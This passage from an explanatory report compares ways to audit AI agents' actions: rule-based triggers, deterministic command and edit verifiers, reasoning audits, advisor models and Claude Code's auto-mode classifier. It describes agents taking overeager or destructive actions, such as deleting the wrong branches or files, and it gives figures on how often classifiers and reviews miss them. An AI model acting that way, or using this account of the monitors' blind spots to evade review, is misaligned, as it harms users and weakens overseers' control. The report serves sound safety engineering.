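
A rule can catch some guessed values. The in-car assistant's rule against identifiers that no tool has returned would work equally well for account or order numbers, though it would still miss numbers that are real but wrong. It doesn't help with values that the agent has to compose itself, such as a date range or a search pattern.

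### A task of ten actions

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove customers who cancelled last year from a mailing list, then send everyone else the newsletter. The table marks which actions a harness would audit under a state-change rule and under an irreversibility rule.

| Action | State-change rule | Irreversibility rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search customer records for cancellations | – | – |
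| 2. Read the newsletter draft | – | – |
| 3. Save a backup of the mailing list | Audit | – |
| 4. Delete 140 addresses from the list | Audit | – |
| 5. Count the remaining addresses | – | – |
| 6. Correct a typo in the newsletter | Audit | – |
| 7. Create an unsent mailing | Audit | – |
| 8. Email a test copy to the user | Audit | Audit |
| 9. Email the newsletter to 2,300 people | Audit | Audit |
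| 10. Permanently delete the backup | Audit | Audit |

The state-change rule audits seven actions and the irreversibility rule audits three. With the costs assumed earlier ($0.50 per audit, plus an average of up to $0.25 for false alarms), auditing the task costs at most $5.25 under the first rule and $2.25 under the second. Some of that money is wasted under either rule, because correcting the typo hardly needs a review, and neither does the test email, which can't be unsent but goes only to the user.

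Suppose the agent took "last year" to mean the past twelve months, when the user meant the previous calendar year. The mistake occurs in action 1, which only reads data, so neither rule triggers an audit there. Under the state-change rule, an auditor sees the consequence at action 4, before the agent has deleted anything, and can compare the dates with the request. Under the irreversibility rule, the first audit comes at action 8, after the agent has deleted the wrong addresses. The auditor could still prevent the harm, but only by checking how the agent built the list as well as the email.

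Action 10 shows a weakness of judging reversibility one action at a time. Action 4 was reversible only because of the backup, so deleting the backup in action 10 makes the earlier deletion permanent. A harness with no record of the backup would have to treat action 4 as irreversible and audit it. That would add one audit, but a reviewer would see the misreading in time.

### What developers tell their models

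Model developers also publish guidance on when a model should stop and ask. It shows what they intend and is not evidence of what their models do.

In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To guard against mistakes in carrying out a task the model has understood, OpenAI recommends precautions that include controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

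*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, generally favours good judgment over strict rules. It says rules make most sense where errors have very serious consequences, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. The first two conditions fit a confident agent about to do something destructive, so this reasoning would support a fixed rule for such actions.

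Several of the criteria above appear in the document. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how many people it affects. They generally hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. They don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. They also list checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" as overcautious behaviour.

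Askell and colleagues tell Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". They acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. For ambiguous requests, both companies instead rely on the model to notice the ambiguity, which the agent in the branch case apparently failed to do.

### Commands and edits with a known right answer

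In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested fast deterministic checks on shell commands (typed instructions to run programs) and code edits.

Althoubi fixed the correct effect for each case before anything ran. A verifier then admitted or refused the action. An action counted as a success if it had the correct effect. It counted as a clean failure if the verifier refused it or it did nothing, because the agent finds out and can try again. It counted as a silent failure if it took effect in the wrong way without any error. Fixing the correct effect first made it possible to count silent failures, which produce no error message.

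The test used 9,930 commands covering 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a public collection. Althoubi produced the rest by altering commands to introduce four faults in equal numbers: a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option. The verifier checked the syntax, looked for the program, and compared the options with those in the program's help text. If it couldn't extract a list of options, it abstained and let the command through.

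| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program only | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and long options | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All checks, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Each command took a median of 2.55 milliseconds to check once the verifier had stored the program's options.

The first two checks have perfect records largely because they repeat the tests used to label the commands. Althoubi labelled a program as missing if a standard lookup failed to find it, and the verifier runs the same lookup. The syntax labels and the syntax check also share a test. The verifier abstains on ambiguous options, which have one dash followed by several letters. This caused no misses because none of the invalid commands contained an invented option of that form. A real agent might well invent one, and the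 verifier would let it through.

Many of these faulty commands would have failed harmlessly without a verifier. A computer can't run a program that doesn't exist, so the agent would normally get an error message and correct itself. The check is more useful when a command has several parts, because the earlier parts may run before the faulty one fails.

False alarms would also outnumber real catches if agents make few such mistakes. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 commands are invalid, with the same mix of faults as in the test. The best version would catch about 19 of them and flag about 69 of the 980 valid ones. Althoubi suggests blocking a command only when the syntax or program check fails, and giving a warning when only the options are in doubt. The harness would then almost never block a valid command. The exceptions include shortcuts users have defined, which the program lookup can miss.

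#### Silent failures in code edits

The experiment on edits is more informative, because a misplaced edit often produces no error. Althoubi expressed 640 edits to 224 Python files in several formats. In most trials the file had changed slightly, for instance by gaining a line, as might happen if a colleague saved work after the agent read the file.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correctly applied to changed files | Silent failures |
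|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Quoted surrounding lines (a "diff") | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When an edit quotes code, the software can compare the quote with the file. It has nothing to compare when an edit gives only line numbers, so if the code has shifted by one line, the software overwrites the wrong code and reports success. Identifying a function by its name was also unsafe. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of those edits changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

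Approximate matching was much riskier for edits with several parts, 39.3% of which failed silently. Althoubi therefore built a stricter method that accepts an exact match only if it is unique, and an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next candidate. This method failed silently once in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. An agent using it would have to retry many more edits, which is worthwhile if each retry takes seconds and a corrupted file would take hours to find.

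None of this tests whether the action was a good idea. Althoubi notes that the verifier has no access to the model's intent and cannot catch a valid command with a harmful effect. The branch deletion presumably used correct syntax and named real branches, so it would have passed. The faults were also artificial. Althoubi tested only 42 commands and 9 edits from an actual model, and all were valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes.

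### Auditing the reasoning before the agent commits to it

*Verify Before You Commit* audits the reasoning behind an answer. Its method, SAVER, runs on every question, however confident the model is.

The model first writes four chains of reasoning under different instructions, such as starting from assumptions or from evidence. The software selects two that differ in structure, to avoid auditing the same mistake twice. The auditor looks for six kinds of fault: missing assumptions, unmet preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations. For each fault, it sets a condition that the repair must meet. The model rewrites only the faulty steps and the auditor checks again, for up to ten rounds.

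To answer a question about an arena's seated capacity, one chain of reasoning estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The auditor marked this as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced the estimate with a figure from a retrieved document. An agent makes much the same mistake when it guesses a parameter.

The main tests used three small models. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the two-fact questions used in the probe experiment:

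| Method | Reasoning with no detected fault | Faulty steps | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 24.9% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 36.7% | 23.9% | 43.1% |
| SAVER without the audit | 42.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| SAVER without the repair | 33.7% | 37.6% | 44.0% |
| SAVER | 81.4% | 9.1% | 43.7% |

The audit and repair removed most of the detected faults but did not make the answers more accurate. Accuracy was 0.1 points higher without the audit and 0.3 points higher without the repair. The pattern was the same on a second set of questions. SAVER's advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning therefore seems to come from writing several candidates and choosing between them.

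The fault counts also favour SAVER. The same auditing procedure scored every method, and only SAVER had revised its reasoning to satisfy that procedure. The procedure still found faults in 19% of SAVER's final reasoning.

The paper's main argument for auditing is that better reasoning could matter more to an agent than to a model answering questions, because an agent may store an unsupported belief and act on it later. But the experiments measured only answers and reasoning, and included no actions that could do damage.

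The paper lists as a limitation that SAVER needs more computation than a single pass, particularly when the reasoning is short, but it doesn't give tokens or seconds. As a rough estimate, if each candidate, audit and repair takes one model call, a question needs at least six calls, and up to 44 if both selected candidates go through all ten rounds. SAVER also cannot adjust the depth of the audit to the difficulty of the task. The paper suggests that later versions could do so based on uncertainty or complexity, which would bring back the problem of estimating them.

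### A verdict the agent cannot overrule

*VReAct* argues for external, binding checks because the usual design has one model choose the strategy, select and format each action, and judge whether the result is good enough. Nothing else can reject the work, so a stuck agent continues until it exhausts its budget. Self-checking is a poor remedy because the model keeps its blind spots, and the agent can ignore a separate checker that only gives advice.

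Each of *VReAct*'s checkers examines one level of the work (the original request, the plan or a single step), so a rejection shows where the fault arose. When an agent reaches the limit on rejections, it stops and reports which level failed.

The pilot tested part of this design on five questions, each requiring four linked facts. All versions of the agent used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

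| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Planner, no checks | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Checks and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Checks, planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The difference between the first and third rows is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The checked agent's second attempt at each question exactly repeated its first, so its eight successes cover only four different questions. The checked versions also had safeguards that don't assess correctness, one of which blocked identical repeated actions. The unchecked agents often failed by calling the same tool over and over, so that safeguard alone could explain the difference. *VReAct* acknowledges this and lists testing the checks and the safeguards separately as future work.

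The pilot was meant to study wrong answers that come with no sign of trouble, but none occurred, because the unchecked agents never got far enough to be confidently wrong. The pilot also didn't test whether a binding check works better than advice, because no version received a verdict that it was free to ignore. The agents' tools could only search and read, so the checks never had a harmful action to block.

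### Too many audits on routine steps, too few on unnamed errors

One objection to rules is that they treat routine actions like dangerous ones. The state-change rule triggered audits of seven of the ten mailing-list actions, and a coding agent's work is largely edits. If most of those audits find nothing, a human reviewer will probably stop reading them carefully, as Anthropic found with permission prompts.

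Rules also miss errors that nobody anticipated. One question in *VReAct* concerned the son of a navigator. The agent planned to find a person in the second step, but to treat that result as a region in the third. The second step returned the wrong man, and the third step used that result. Every check passed, because each result was present, was of the type its own step required, and appeared in a source. A check that compared types across steps would have caught the mismatch, but the pilot didn't include one.

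Writing the rules is difficult. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations of ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A developer who used a model to turn a written policy into code would have to check the result closely. Dantas and colleagues also describe a study of household agents in which monitoring during the task reduced unsafe actions by 65%. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies.

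The usual reply is to run fast deterministic checks on every action and keep expensive audits for listed classes. Anthropic's auto mode has tiers of roughly this kind. The audit rule supports this division, because a check that costs almost nothing and raises no false alarms is worth running at any error rate, while a $0.50 audit needs a reasonable chance of preventing a serious loss.

In the mailing-list task, a builder might require audits only for deleting records and for sending messages to anyone other than the user. The harness would then audit actions 4, 9 and 10. This rule requires as many audits as the irreversibility rule, but it gives a reviewer a chance to catch the misreading before the agent deletes any addresses, and it doesn't audit the test email.

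Builders can also add to the fast checks as they find new errors. In *VReAct*'s pilot, an agent submitted a blank template as its answer. All seven deterministic answer checks accepted it, but a model judge caught it. A three-line check could then detect the same mistake without a model. *VReAct* recommends using a judge during development, writing coded checks for the errors it repeatedly catches, and keeping it in operation for errors that code can't check for. Informal runs with larger models suggest that such errors become more important as models improve. The agents in those runs gave fluent answers that their sources didn't support, and only the judge rejected them.

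This reply deals with over-calling better than with unnamed errors. For the mailing list, a fast check could confirm that the agent deleted exactly the 140 addresses it had found, but both numbers would come from the same mistaken search. An auditor at action 4 could catch the error by comparing the dates with the user's request, unless it also read "last year" as the past twelve months.

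## A deployed tool that the agent calls at its own discretion

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes a tool for developers that pairs a working model with an advisor model. The working model decides for itself whether to consult the advisor partway through a task. The advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises. Anthropic launched the tool in April 2026 and has since published measurements of what happens when a prompt makes its models call the advisor more often. The models involved, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable.

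### An empty call and a full transcript

A developer adds the advisor to the agent's list of tools. The agent consults it by making a call with no content. Anthropic's server then sends the advisor the full transcript, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, every tool result, and whatever the agent has written so far in its current turn. The server adds the advisor's text reply to the agent's context, and the agent continues.

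Because the call is empty, the agent can't narrow the question. If the agent in the branch case could have written the question, it might have asked only whether its matching pattern was correct. An advisor that reads the whole transcript sees the user's request to "clean up old branches" and may notice that it is ambiguous. But the advisor also reads the agent's account, which could sway it. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results with critics that read the agent's record, so it is unclear how much this matters.

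The empty call is less suitable for auditing a single action, because the advisor reviews the conversation so far and doesn't see the next command unless the agent has already written it out. An agent could list the branches, get sensible advice about old branches in general, and then write a pattern that matches too many branches.

The advisor has no tools, so in the "cancel my job" case it could not have looked up who owned the job, although it could have told the agent to. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* would not count such a call as a check, because the advisor brings no outside evidence.

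The agent can depart from the advice, but Anthropic suggests instructing it to give the advice "serious weight" and to adapt only if a recommended step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. A passing test that the agent ran itself is not enough, since the test may not cover the problem the advice addresses. If the agent's evidence conflicts with the advice, it should state the conflict and call again, because the advisor may have given that evidence too little weight. These instructions are a sensible way to handle an agent that is confidently wrong, because they don't treat confidence alone as a reason to overrule the advisor. But they are only instructions, whereas *VReAct* requires a verdict that the controlling software enforces.

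If the advisor is overloaded, takes too long or can't fit the transcript into its context, the agent receives an error and continues without advice. The same happens once the agent reaches any per-turn call limit the developer has set. This is reasonable for a source of advice, but a developer who wanted an audit before every destructive command would need the harness to hold the command until a review succeeded.

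### What a call costs and what it gains

The advisor's reply is typically 400 to 700 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that model companies charge for). Including its hidden reasoning, the total is 1,400 to 1,800 tokens. On hard reasoning tasks, Anthropic measured averages of about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call. Capping the total at 2,048 reduced the average to between 630 and 840 with no detectable loss of quality, but the test had only 40 cases per configuration, so it could easily have missed a modest loss.

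The developer also pays for the advisor to read the transcript, at the advisor's higher rates. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* notes that calls late in a long session use more input tokens, because the transcript is longer by then. Storing what the advisor has already read saves money only from about the third call.

In a worked example from *Advisor* (Avilla, 2026), a Sonnet 5 agent designed an interface for refunding payments and consulted Opus 5 once. The consultation cost $0.07, a third of the session's $0.21 total.

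If a call costs $0.07 instead of the $0.50 assumed in the earlier examples, with $5 at stake and the other assumptions unchanged, the audit rule makes a call worthwhile once the probability of an error exceeds about 10%, rather than 23%. Most of the expected cost of a call then comes from false alarms. This is only an illustration, because the 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are assumptions, and Anthropic's figures measure the success of whole tasks rather than how often the advisor catches an error or objects to sound work.

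In the launch figures in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 with an Opus 4.6 advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software problems in nine programming languages. It also cost 11.9% less per task. However, Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the version with the advisor had reasoning turned off and a special coding prompt. Turning off reasoning could account for some or all of the saving, and the prompt may have contributed to the higher score.

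The comparison for Haiku is cleaner because Anthropic turned reasoning off in both runs and did not use the coding prompt in either. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require searching the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. With 1,266 questions, a difference this large is not chance. A small model can therefore make good use of a much stronger one, but the gain could have come entirely from a better search strategy, without the advisor catching any mistakes.

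Newer figures come from a setup that makes about one call per task. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 with a Fable 5 advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. The podcast SuperDataScience gives the underlying results for 482 tasks. Sonnet 5 alone passed about 75% at $0.75 per task, the pair passed 84% at $1.40, and Fable 5 alone passed 92% at over $2, so each additional task solved by adding the advisor cost about $7. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a failed task costs, as the audit rule would suggest. Anthropic also notes that the benefit shrinks as the working model's ability approaches the advisor's.

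### Four moments to call

In its launch post, Anthropic describes an agent that consults the advisor when it meets a decision it "can't reasonably solve", which requires the agent to recognise the difficulty. The detailed prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding ties calls more to the stage of the work, with a target of two or three calls per task.

The agent should first call the advisor after orientation (finding files, fetching a source, seeing what is there) but before substantive work (writing, editing, declaring an answer). An advisor without tools knows only what the transcript contains, so it has little to work with if the agent hasn't read anything yet. A call is also less useful once the agent has settled on an approach. Anthropic holds that the advisor adds most of its value on the first call, "before the approach crystallizes". The prompt tells the agent to call before committing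 to an interpretation or building on an assumption, which is where the agents in the branch and job cases went wrong.

The agent should also call the advisor when it is stuck: errors keep recurring, the approach isn't converging, or the results don't fit. These signs appear in the transcript, so the advisor can study the failed attempts. They also don't depend on the agent's confidence, so three identical error messages are a reason to ask even if the agent is sure that its next attempt will work.

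A change of approach is another reason to call the tool. Anthropic lists it without a separate explanation, but the reasoning is similar to that for the first call, because the agent is about to commit itself again, probably on new assumptions. It may also be abandoning work that needed only a small correction.

The agent makes the last call when it believes it has finished. By then the transcript contains the changes and the test results, so the advisor can compare them with the original request. Anthropic recommends this call especially for difficult tasks, and tells the agent to save its work first because the session could end while the advisor is replying.

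Saving first is good advice for a file on the developer's own machine, but some tasks end with an action that nobody can undo. In the mailing-list example, by the time the agent believes it has finished, it has already emailed 2,300 people and permanently deleted the backup. For tasks like this, a builder would have to place the last call before the final action, as a rule based on irreversibility does.

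Anthropic advises against calling the tool repeatedly when each step follows directly from the output the agent has just read.

Avilla's refund agent times its calls to the advisor differently. Its instructions list the decisions that would be hard to reverse once other programs depend on them, such as how the interface handles repeated requests, and leave routine drafting to the agent. Repeated requests matter because mobile phones on poor connections often send the same request twice, and a second refund costs money. The agent consulted the advisor once and reported that the advice had led it to store a record of each refund request before executing it, and to add a separate check that total refunds never exceed the original payment.

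The outcome looks good, but the evidence is weak. Avilla did not run the agent without the advisor for comparison. The developer receives Opus 5's advice in unreadable form, so the agent's own account is the only evidence of which improvements came from the advice. The instructions had also listed repeated requests as a reason to consult the advisor. The run therefore shows that an agent can follow a list of important decisions, which is easier than recognising one that is not on the list.

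### Agents that don't ask

The tool's description encourages the working model to call the advisor near the start of complex tasks and when it runs into difficulty. Anthropic finds this description sufficient for most research tasks, but without extra instructions the model tends to call the advisor too rarely in some kinds of work, particularly coding. Haiku 4.5 calls it sparingly, which suits lookups but reduces quality on coding. Opus usually calls it at an appropriate rate.

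Anthropic's evidence that models call the advisor too rarely comes mostly from tests in which it made them call more often and their results improved. In one test, if the agent hadn't called the advisor in its first turn (one response from the model, usually ending in tool calls), the software added a short reminder before the second. The reminder said that the agent hadn't yet consulted the advisor and should do so now if the task involved a design decision that wasn't obvious or a possible failure it hadn't ruled out.

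| Model or kind of work | Change with the reminder |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Pass rate about 7 points higher |
| Sonnet | No measurable effect |
| Opus | Pass rate slightly lower |
| Work where the first call normally came at turn 7 or later | Performance 3 to 4 points lower |
| Browsing work where the usual call rate was 86% | No loss |

The first figure may not apply to newer models. An earlier version of the documentation gave it for Haiku models in general, but Anthropic now limits it to Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 5.5 is already available.

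The reminder left the decision to the agent, but Haiku 4.5 called the advisor immediately in 98% of the attempts that received it, and Sonnet did so in 74%. So the gain for Haiku mainly shows that a call at turn 2 helped on tasks where Haiku hadn't yet made one. It doesn't show that Haiku can judge when it needs advice, even when prompted to consider the question.

Sonnet's result is a reason not to measure success by the number of calls. Sonnet called the tool immediately in three-quarters of the attempts where it was reminded, but the pass rate didn't measurably change. Some of those agents might have called the tool later anyway, in which case the reminder only made the call happen sooner.

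Making a call earlier can do harm. Anthropic explains that an early call may come before the agent has read the problem or gathered context, and may replace a better-timed one. That would account for the loss of 3 to 4 points on work where agents normally waited until turn 7 or later. However, Anthropic reports this as a correlation, and such work may differ in other ways, such as needing a lot of reading before any plan makes sense.

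Anthropic's remedy is to measure when the agent usually makes its first call and set the reminder later than that. If the first call usually comes at turn 7, a reminder at turn 8 reaches only the runs in which the agent has not yet called the tool. When the workload mixes short and long tasks, a reminder at turn 3 lets two-turn tasks finish before it appears.

Some developers also tell the agent to reserve the advisor "for genuine uncertainty". Anthropic advises them to leave out the reminder, because the two instructions conflict. The uncertainty instruction makes the call depend on the agent's own doubt. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were often confident about failing work, so a builder should have a good reason to prefer this instruction.

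Developers can save money by lowering a Claude model's effort level, which controls how much work it puts into a response. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, warns that if the level is too low, the model makes fewer tool calls and skips checks it would normally run on its own. Consulting the advisor is also a tool call, so an agent at low effort might consult it less often. To reduce the cost of coding, Anthropic recommends medium effort for a Sonnet agent with an Opus advisor. A developer who follows that advice should check whether the agent still calls the advisor as often.

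### A checkpoint before the first change

For coding with Haiku, Anthropic offers a stricter prompt with what it calls a hard rule. The agent must call the advisor before it first writes or edits a file or runs a command that changes something. Commands that only read are exempt. Anthropic describes the rule as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment" and applies it even to one-line edits.

Like the state-change rule, this rule depends on the action, but it applies only to the first change in a task. In the branch case, the deletion was the first change, so the rule would have required a call before anything was lost. In the mailing-list task, it would have required a call before the agent saved the backup. The transcript would already have included the search over the wrong dates, so the advisor could have caught the misreading. After that one call, the agent could have deleted addresses,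 emailed the newsletter and deleted the backup without asking again.

The agent could also satisfy the rule with a poorly timed call. A call counts if it comes in the same turn as the change or in any earlier turn, so the agent could consult the advisor before listing any branches.

Anthropic tested prompts that closely resembled the published ones but lacked the exemption for commands that only read:

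| Model | Kind of work | Change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Coding | About +7.5 points |
| Haiku | Browsing and comprehension (1,266 questions) | About −4 points |
| Opus | Tasks where it had called too rarely | +7 to +10 points |
| Opus | Mixed work | Roughly no change |

The Haiku figures compare the whole prompt with the tool's built-in description. Besides the hard rule, the prompt covers the four moments to call the tool, how to treat its advice, and design questions that involve no files, so the rule may account for only part of the gain on coding.

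The 4-point loss on browsing is large enough to take seriously, though it is at the edge of what chance might produce. If accuracy was near 40% in both runs, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2 points. Agents may have done worse because the prompt led them to call the advisor before they had found anything for it to assess. Whatever the cause, a prompt that helps an agent write code may not help it look things up. Anthropic suggests using the strict prompt only for work that is mostly coding, or switching it on when an existing signal identifies the task as coding.

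For Opus, Anthropic tested a shorter addition to the prompt that contains the hard rule and the advice on design questions. The overall pass rate may have stayed flat because Opus under-called on very few tasks. If these were 5% of the total, a gain of 8.5 points on them would raise the overall rate by only 0.4 points, which would be hard to detect. Alternatively, losses on other tasks may have offset the gain. If Opus had under-called on a quarter of the tasks, the rest would have had to lose nearly 3 points on average to cancel the gain. Some loss is plausible, because Anthropic reports that the prompt made Opus over-call on tasks whose first action needed no planning. Anthropic recommends the rule only to developers who have seen Opus skip calls that would have helped.

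Martin also warns about broad instructions to verify. He planted old-fashioned instructions in a customer-support agent's prompts. When told to "verify twice", Opus 5 looked up every refund order a second time, and when told to be as thorough as possible, it ran dozens of unnecessary searches. With Opus 5.5, removing all the planted faults cut costs by 9% and raised accuracy by about 2 points. The accuracy gain came from removing other faults, such as contradictory refund rules, so this is evidence that needless checks waste money but not that they cause errors. Newer models seem to take such instructions more literally, so a strict rule written for Haiku 4.5 may need retesting when the developer changes models.

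### Enforcing the call

The hard rule is text in a prompt, so the agent can ignore it. Developers can force a call on a particular request with some models, but the newest ones, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls. Anthropic tells developers to use the reminder with these models instead. Developers could still enforce the rule in the harness by blocking the first change until an advisor call appears in the model's response.

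In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model decides when to call the tool. Anthropic describes the timing as "model-driven rather than rule-based", and no setting caps or forces calls. According to Anthropic, the model tends to call at about the same moments that the coding prompt recommends, although Anthropic doesn't mention changes of approach in this description. A user who wants more or fewer calls has to ask the model for them.

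The advisor can also be missing without the user noticing. If Anthropic's server rejects a particular pairing of models, Claude Code resends the request without the advisor and shows the user no error. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure, only the main agent can consult the advisor. If the main agent hands a deletion to a subordinate agent, the subordinate cannot consult the advisor before carrying it out. Anthropic recommends using the advisor to plan an approach, get past an obstacle and review work before finishing, but none of these guarantees a review just before a subordinate agent acts.

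### Better plans or fewer mistakes

Anthropic's measurements can't separate the advisor's effect as a planner from its effect as a reviewer. If a stronger model proposes a better design on the first call, the pass rate rises even if a reviewer would have found no error in the agent's own plan. The early call, which Anthropic emphasizes most, is largely a planning call, so a gain from it is weak evidence about whether an audit would stop a bad deletion.

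A builder could test the advisor as a reviewer by letting the agent finish its plan and write out its proposed action, then asking the advisor only whether to proceed. It would also help to use an advisor of the same ability as the agent, which the tool allows, because less of any gain would then come from the advisor being a better planner.

Most of the measurements also come from benchmarks that Anthropic describes only as internal. It reports these measurements without margins of error and mostly without the number of tasks. Anthropic sells the tool, but it has also published several results in which prompts made performance worse, which is some reason to trust the others.

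Anthropic does not report how confident the models were when they skipped a call, which is the most important gap in this evidence for agents that are confidently wrong. Haiku might have skipped calls because it was sure of its plan, or because it had doubts but didn't think of the advisor. It almost always complied with the reminder, which suggests that it was not firmly convinced the calls were unnecessary, but it may just have been following the instruction.

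Comparing runs with and without calls would not show whether the skipped calls mattered. Suppose advice raises success on hard tasks from 40% to 50%, while the agent completes 90% of easy tasks unaided. If it consults the advisor only on hard tasks, runs with a call will succeed 50% of the time and runs without one 90%, so the advice will look harmful. To avoid this, the harness could randomly select half of the tasks where the agent reaches its first change without having consulted the advisor. It would record the agent's confidence in all of these tasks, get advice on the selected half and pass it to the agent, then compare the results with those of the other half.

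The developer would need to read the advice to see which errors the advisor caught. When the newest Opus is the advisor, Anthropic encrypts the advice so that only the agent receives its text. The developer can then see that the agent consulted the advisor, but not whether the advisor objected. Opus 4.8 returns advice that the developer can read.

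## Deployed checks that run without the agent's decision

Claude Code also has checks that run whether or not the agent asks for them. Until August 2026, it normally stopped for a person's approval before running a command or changing a file. Most new sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic has published the classifier's error rates and compared it with human reviewers, and outside researchers have tested it on harder cases.

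### When a person approves every action

Users arrange to see fewer permission prompts because the prompts interrupt them. A prompt before every command would in principle give almost complete coverage, so avoiding prompts reduces coverage even when reviewers make no mistakes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

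Users who keep the prompts on approve 97% of them, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, a competing coding tool, has an automatic reviewer partly because people stop paying close attention to repeated prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.) A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that file contains, so even an attentive user has little information for judging it. Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing commands before they run, because the commands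 an agent ran may never appear in a code change (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

A builder can also reduce permission prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Anthropic found that running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut them by 84% in internal use. However, users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs network access breaks the isolation.

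### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode lets read-only tools, such as file reads and searches, run without review because they can't change anything. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits and reverse them with git. The classifier reviews every other action that the user hasn't written a specific rule for, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and requests to start a subordinate agent. Auto mode suspends any user rule that would allow arbitrary code to run, since the most dangerous commands could otherwise skip the classifier.

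These exemptions combine the state-change rule with a rough test of reversibility. They save time on the reading and editing that make up much of a coding agent's work, but the classifier never sees the exempted edits. If one of those edits overwrites an uncommitted draft, the user may lose it.

The classifier is another Claude model, Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now Sonnet 5 by default. It checks each action against more than twenty rules covering irreversible loss, weakened security, untrusted code or services, and steps that bypass review or affect other people. It then looks for listed exceptions and for evidence that the user authorised the action. Following its instructions, it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

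The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. It is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic spends compute on reasoning only for the few that don't.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code denies an action if the review returns no verdict. If the advisor is unavailable, however, the agent continues without advice. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions. The agent may therefore stop fewer actions because of its own doubts, which leaves more for the classifier to catch.

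### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused at the time or flagged afterwards.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Of 500 harmless actions sent to the classifier, the first stage alone would block about 42 and the full pipeline about 2. But the full pipeline would miss about 9 of the 52 overeager actions, while the first stage alone would miss 3 or 4.

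The value of the second stage depends on how common overeager actions are and how much they cost. If one in 100 classified actions is overeager, the second stage prevents about 80 false blocks per 1,000 classified actions and lets through about one more overeager action. At $5 per false alarm, as in the earlier examples, the second stage saves money if that additional overeager action costs less than about $400.

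The miss rates are rough estimates. With 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these same cases, so its 6.6% miss rate may be too low. The set contains only actions that somebody noticed, and the ones nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

### What a false alarm costs

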